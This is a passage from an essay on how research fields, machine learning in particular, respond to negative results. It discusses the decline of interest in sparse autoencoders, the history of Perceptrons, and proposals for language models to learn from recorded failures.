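Readers' reactions also depend on who accepts the criticism and where it appears. In Eriksson and Simpson (2013), *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, 96 Americans imagined hearing about a remarkable finding in a prestigious journal and then about a report that contradicted it. They rated how likely the original finding was to be correct:

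| Where the contradicting report appeared | Original researchers silent | Original researchers accept the report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A low-ranked online journal | 79% | 42% |
| The same prestigious journal | 50% | 16% |

The scenario was hypothetical, and each person rated all four versions, so some may have guessed the study's purpose. Eriksson and Simpson therefore asked 73 people with at least a master's degree in social science about a real finding and a real critique of it. Belief in the finding fell by about 21 points when participants heard that the critique had appeared in the same journal, and by about 9 when they heard it was in a lower-ranked one. After they read the details of both studies, belief fell further by a similar amount in both groups, so the details did not close the gap between them.

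Publishing a critique in the same journal seems to help less in practice. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?* (Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer) reviewed critical comments that the *American Economic Review* published on its own papers between 2010 and 2020. Other researchers barely cited the comments, and the original papers' citations did not change even when a comment found substantive problems. The critics and the original researchers often disagreed about whether the original contribution still stood. This weakens the case for a refutations track at machine learning conferences, unless the track also leads the original researchers to concede.

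Evidence from retractions is reassuring for researchers who fear that conceding an error will damage their reputation. According to Coupé and Reed, a 2013 study by Lu and colleagues found that after a retraction, earlier papers by the researchers involved lost about 7% of their annual citations, but that there was no loss when the researchers had reported the error themselves.

### Sparse autoencoder research after March 2025

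Google DeepMind's report on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) is a favorable test of whether a published failure changes a field, because the team had itself done much to promote SAEs. The counts below come from the review by Lamsiyah and colleagues, who sorted 138 SAE studies by year and main topic:

| Year | All studies | Designing SAEs | Safety and alignment | Speech and multimodal models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
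| 2023 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 18 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 2025 | 53 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 2026, to October 12 | 66 | 10 | 9 | 11 |

Researchers did not abandon SAEs, but Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating these counts as a growth curve. They dated each study by the version they cited, so a 2024 preprint published at a conference in 2025 counts toward 2025. Much of the work dated 2025 must have begun before the DeepMind report, and we can't tell from yearly totals whether the pace changed in March.

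Research on SAEs may still have grown more slowly than research on other topics. At its 2026 pace, the review would include about 85 studies for the full year, nearly five times the 2024 total, while submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in two years. The comparison is rough because the review covers a selection of studies and arXiv's figure covers all submissions.

The mix of topics also changed. Studies mainly about SAE design fell from 28% of the total in 2024 to 15% in 2026, while work on speech and multimodal models rose from none to 17%. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind had advised SAE researchers to put much less effort into reconstructing activations more accurately from fewer features, and more into finding out why SAEs failed at practical tasks. The shift fits that advice, but researchers often move from designing a method to applying it as it matures.

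The effect of the report is hard to isolate because other people were reaching similar conclusions. Smith and colleagues called their probing results disheartening "but not enough to pivot on their own". They also pointed to other groups' failures with probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. A researcher who commented on their post had already moved to other work.

agarriga, in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, describes the DeepMind report as the apparent turning point but gives other reasons for the growing discontent. An interpretability group led by Lee Sharkey gave up on SAEs for theoretical reasons and began to break down a model's weights instead of its activations. Another reason was the work of Heap and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, who found that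 SAEs scored about as well on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, as on trained ones. The DeepMind report may have mattered mainly because it gathered such doubts in one place and came from a team that readers would have expected to defend SAEs.

Negative results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have influenced later experiments. Korznikov and colleagues cite the DeepMind post and give the growing number of negative results as a reason for comparing SAEs with partly random ones. Researchers also turned failed experiments into standard tests. Smith and colleagues mention that an unsuccessful attempt to remove knowledge from a model with SAEs became part of SAEBench, a collection of tests for new SAEs. Wang and colleagues used AxBench, the benchmark on which SAEs had lost to simpler methods, to measure how well their 90 SAEs could steer a model. When a negative result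 comes with a reusable test, even researchers who reject its conclusion can use the test to show that a newer version does better.

Some people kept using SAEs for the kinds of task on which they had done badly in those tests. In October 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire described putting SAE probes into production with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information. This is a classification task with a known target, and SAE probes had usually failed to beat ordinary probes on such tasks.

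### Failures that people take too far

agarriga also describes meeting people who say that SAEs don't work and imply that researchers should do something else. agarriga considers this an overcorrection, despite having found SAEs no help in agarriga's own research.

Negative results can become harsher as people retell them. In agarriga's summary, the DeepMind team stopped working on SAEs and turned to probes. The team had written that it was "not committing to giving up on SAEs" and that it might return to them if somebody made progress on their main defects. It listed several new directions, but probes were not among them. agarriga is sympathetic to SAEs, so hostility can't explain the difference.

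agarriga's argument for continuing is that SAEs may rest on a wrong assumption about how models store concepts, and that a version built on a better assumption might work. This could be true, but people can defend any failed method in this way. Smith and colleagues conceded that it is "extremely hard to distinguish between fundamental issues and fixable issues".

A failure should change people's minds more when the experiment was more likely to detect a real effect. Holzmeister and colleagues cite an estimated fall from 56% to 6%, which comes from psychology replications. With the illustrative numbers used earlier for machine learning, where a technique that works still fails one trial in five, a single failure would lower 56% to only about 22%. Someone who gave a failed machine learning trial as much weight as a failed psychology replication would abandon sound ideas too early.

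A method that has been wrongly dismissed can stay dismissed for a long time, because the people who dismissed it have little reason to run the experiment that would correct them. People who wrongly believe in a method keep using it and may notice that it doesn't work. In the model of Nissen and colleagues, testing likewise stops once the community rejects a claim.

The best-known example in machine learning is *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert's 1969 book about an early type of neural network with one layer of adjustable weights. A perceptron adds up weighted evidence from many detectors and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. Minsky and Papert proved that if each detector covers only a limited part of a picture, no choice of weights will let the perceptron correctly determine, for every possible shape, whether it is in one piece. Whether a long shape is connected can depend on how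 details at its two ends combine, and a perceptron can only add up the evidence from each end separately.

Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but they also guessed that extending the approach to several layers would be sterile, although they presented this as an intuition for others to confirm or reject. Interest in neural networks declined during the following decade. Historians disagree about how much the book contributed, because interest was already shifting to other approaches. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams drew wide attention to backpropagation, a practical way to train networks with several layers, the kind used in today's language models.

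Readers who took the book as a verdict on all neural networks applied a result about one design to a whole family of designs. Similarly, the 2024 tests of SAEs on tasks with known targets can't rule out that a related method will find a model's concepts. Parrish and colleagues guarded against this kind of mistake by cautioning readers not to rule out debate in general.

### Would language models make better use of failures?

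Researchers may keep citing findings that failed to replicate partly because they never see the failed replications. Holzmeister and colleagues describe a new tool that links a database of replications to Zotero, a program for managing references, so that users can see whether anyone has tried to replicate a study. A similar tool for machine learning would need a comparable list of failed attempts.

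Lee argues that language models make such lists worth creating. In Lee's view, leaving failures in the file drawer made sense when finding a record of one took more effort than repeating the experiment. A language model can search many records quickly, so it could warn researchers before they spend months on an approach that others have abandoned. This part of the argument is persuasive, and it holds regardless of what the model learned in training, as long as somebody writes the failures down.

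Lee also suspects that models trained on mostly positive literature overestimate the chance that new ideas will work. This doesn't necessarily follow, because the literature also contains general statements about failure. Lee cites a paper which reports that more than 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials are never approved. A model that had learned this figure could give a new drug low odds without having read about any failed trials. But it would lack information about which approaches had failed and why, which is missing from the published record.

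Lee proposes an experiment to test for overoptimism but has not run it. Researchers would take 200 to 500 completed clinical trials, show language models only what was known at the start of each, and ask for the probability of success. Lee would then measure how well the models ranked the trials (by AUROC, the same score used for the harmful-request detectors) and look at the probabilities they gave to trials that failed.

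Neither measure can show that a model is overoptimistic. If a model added 20 percentage points to every estimate, the AUROC would not change because the ranking would stay the same. The probabilities given to failed trials are also misleading by themselves. Suppose 100 trials each have a 40% chance of success and 60 fail. A perfectly calibrated model would give 40% to all of them, including the 60 failures. A better test compares the average predicted probability with the share of trials that succeeded. Researchers would also need to use trials that finished after the models' training data ended, since the models may otherwise have been trained on the results.

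Lee's other proposed experiment would test whether records of failure improve models' predictions. Models would answer the same prediction questions with no extra information, with related successes, with related failures, with both, or with both plus an analysis of why the failures happened. Lee expects that seeing only successes would make predictions worse than seeing nothing. The results could also matter for peer review. Lee cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026, and if models do overrate new ideas, they may be lenient when reviewing papers with overstated claims.

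Lee's closest evidence comes from chemistry. Toniato and colleagues (2025) included failed reactions in a language model's training data and found that it predicted reaction outcomes more accurately. A chemist can record exactly which substances went into a reaction and what came out. A note that a machine learning method didn't work is much less informative, because the cause may have been a bug or too little tuning. The chemistry result supports keeping detailed records of failure, but it is weak evidence for keeping the vague ones that most abandoned projects would leave.

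AI agents that run experiments could make detailed records much easier to keep. A person has to stop and write up a failed project, but an agent can log its instructions, code and results as it works. The log would include the number of attempts, which readers of a published success usually can't see. It could also provide the automatic, time-stamped record that one student interviewed by Hofman and colleagues wanted.

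When people used agents to reproduce ICML papers in 2026, separate teams got conflicting results for about 11% of them, so a model that learned from every run marked as a failure would pick up many false lessons. Agents could reduce this problem by also running their code on a task where the method is known to work and logging both results. Researchers who have lost interest in an idea seldom run this check, but agents could do it routinely. Many of the logs will belong to companies, though, which have the same commercial reasons to keep them private as they have for other failed projects.
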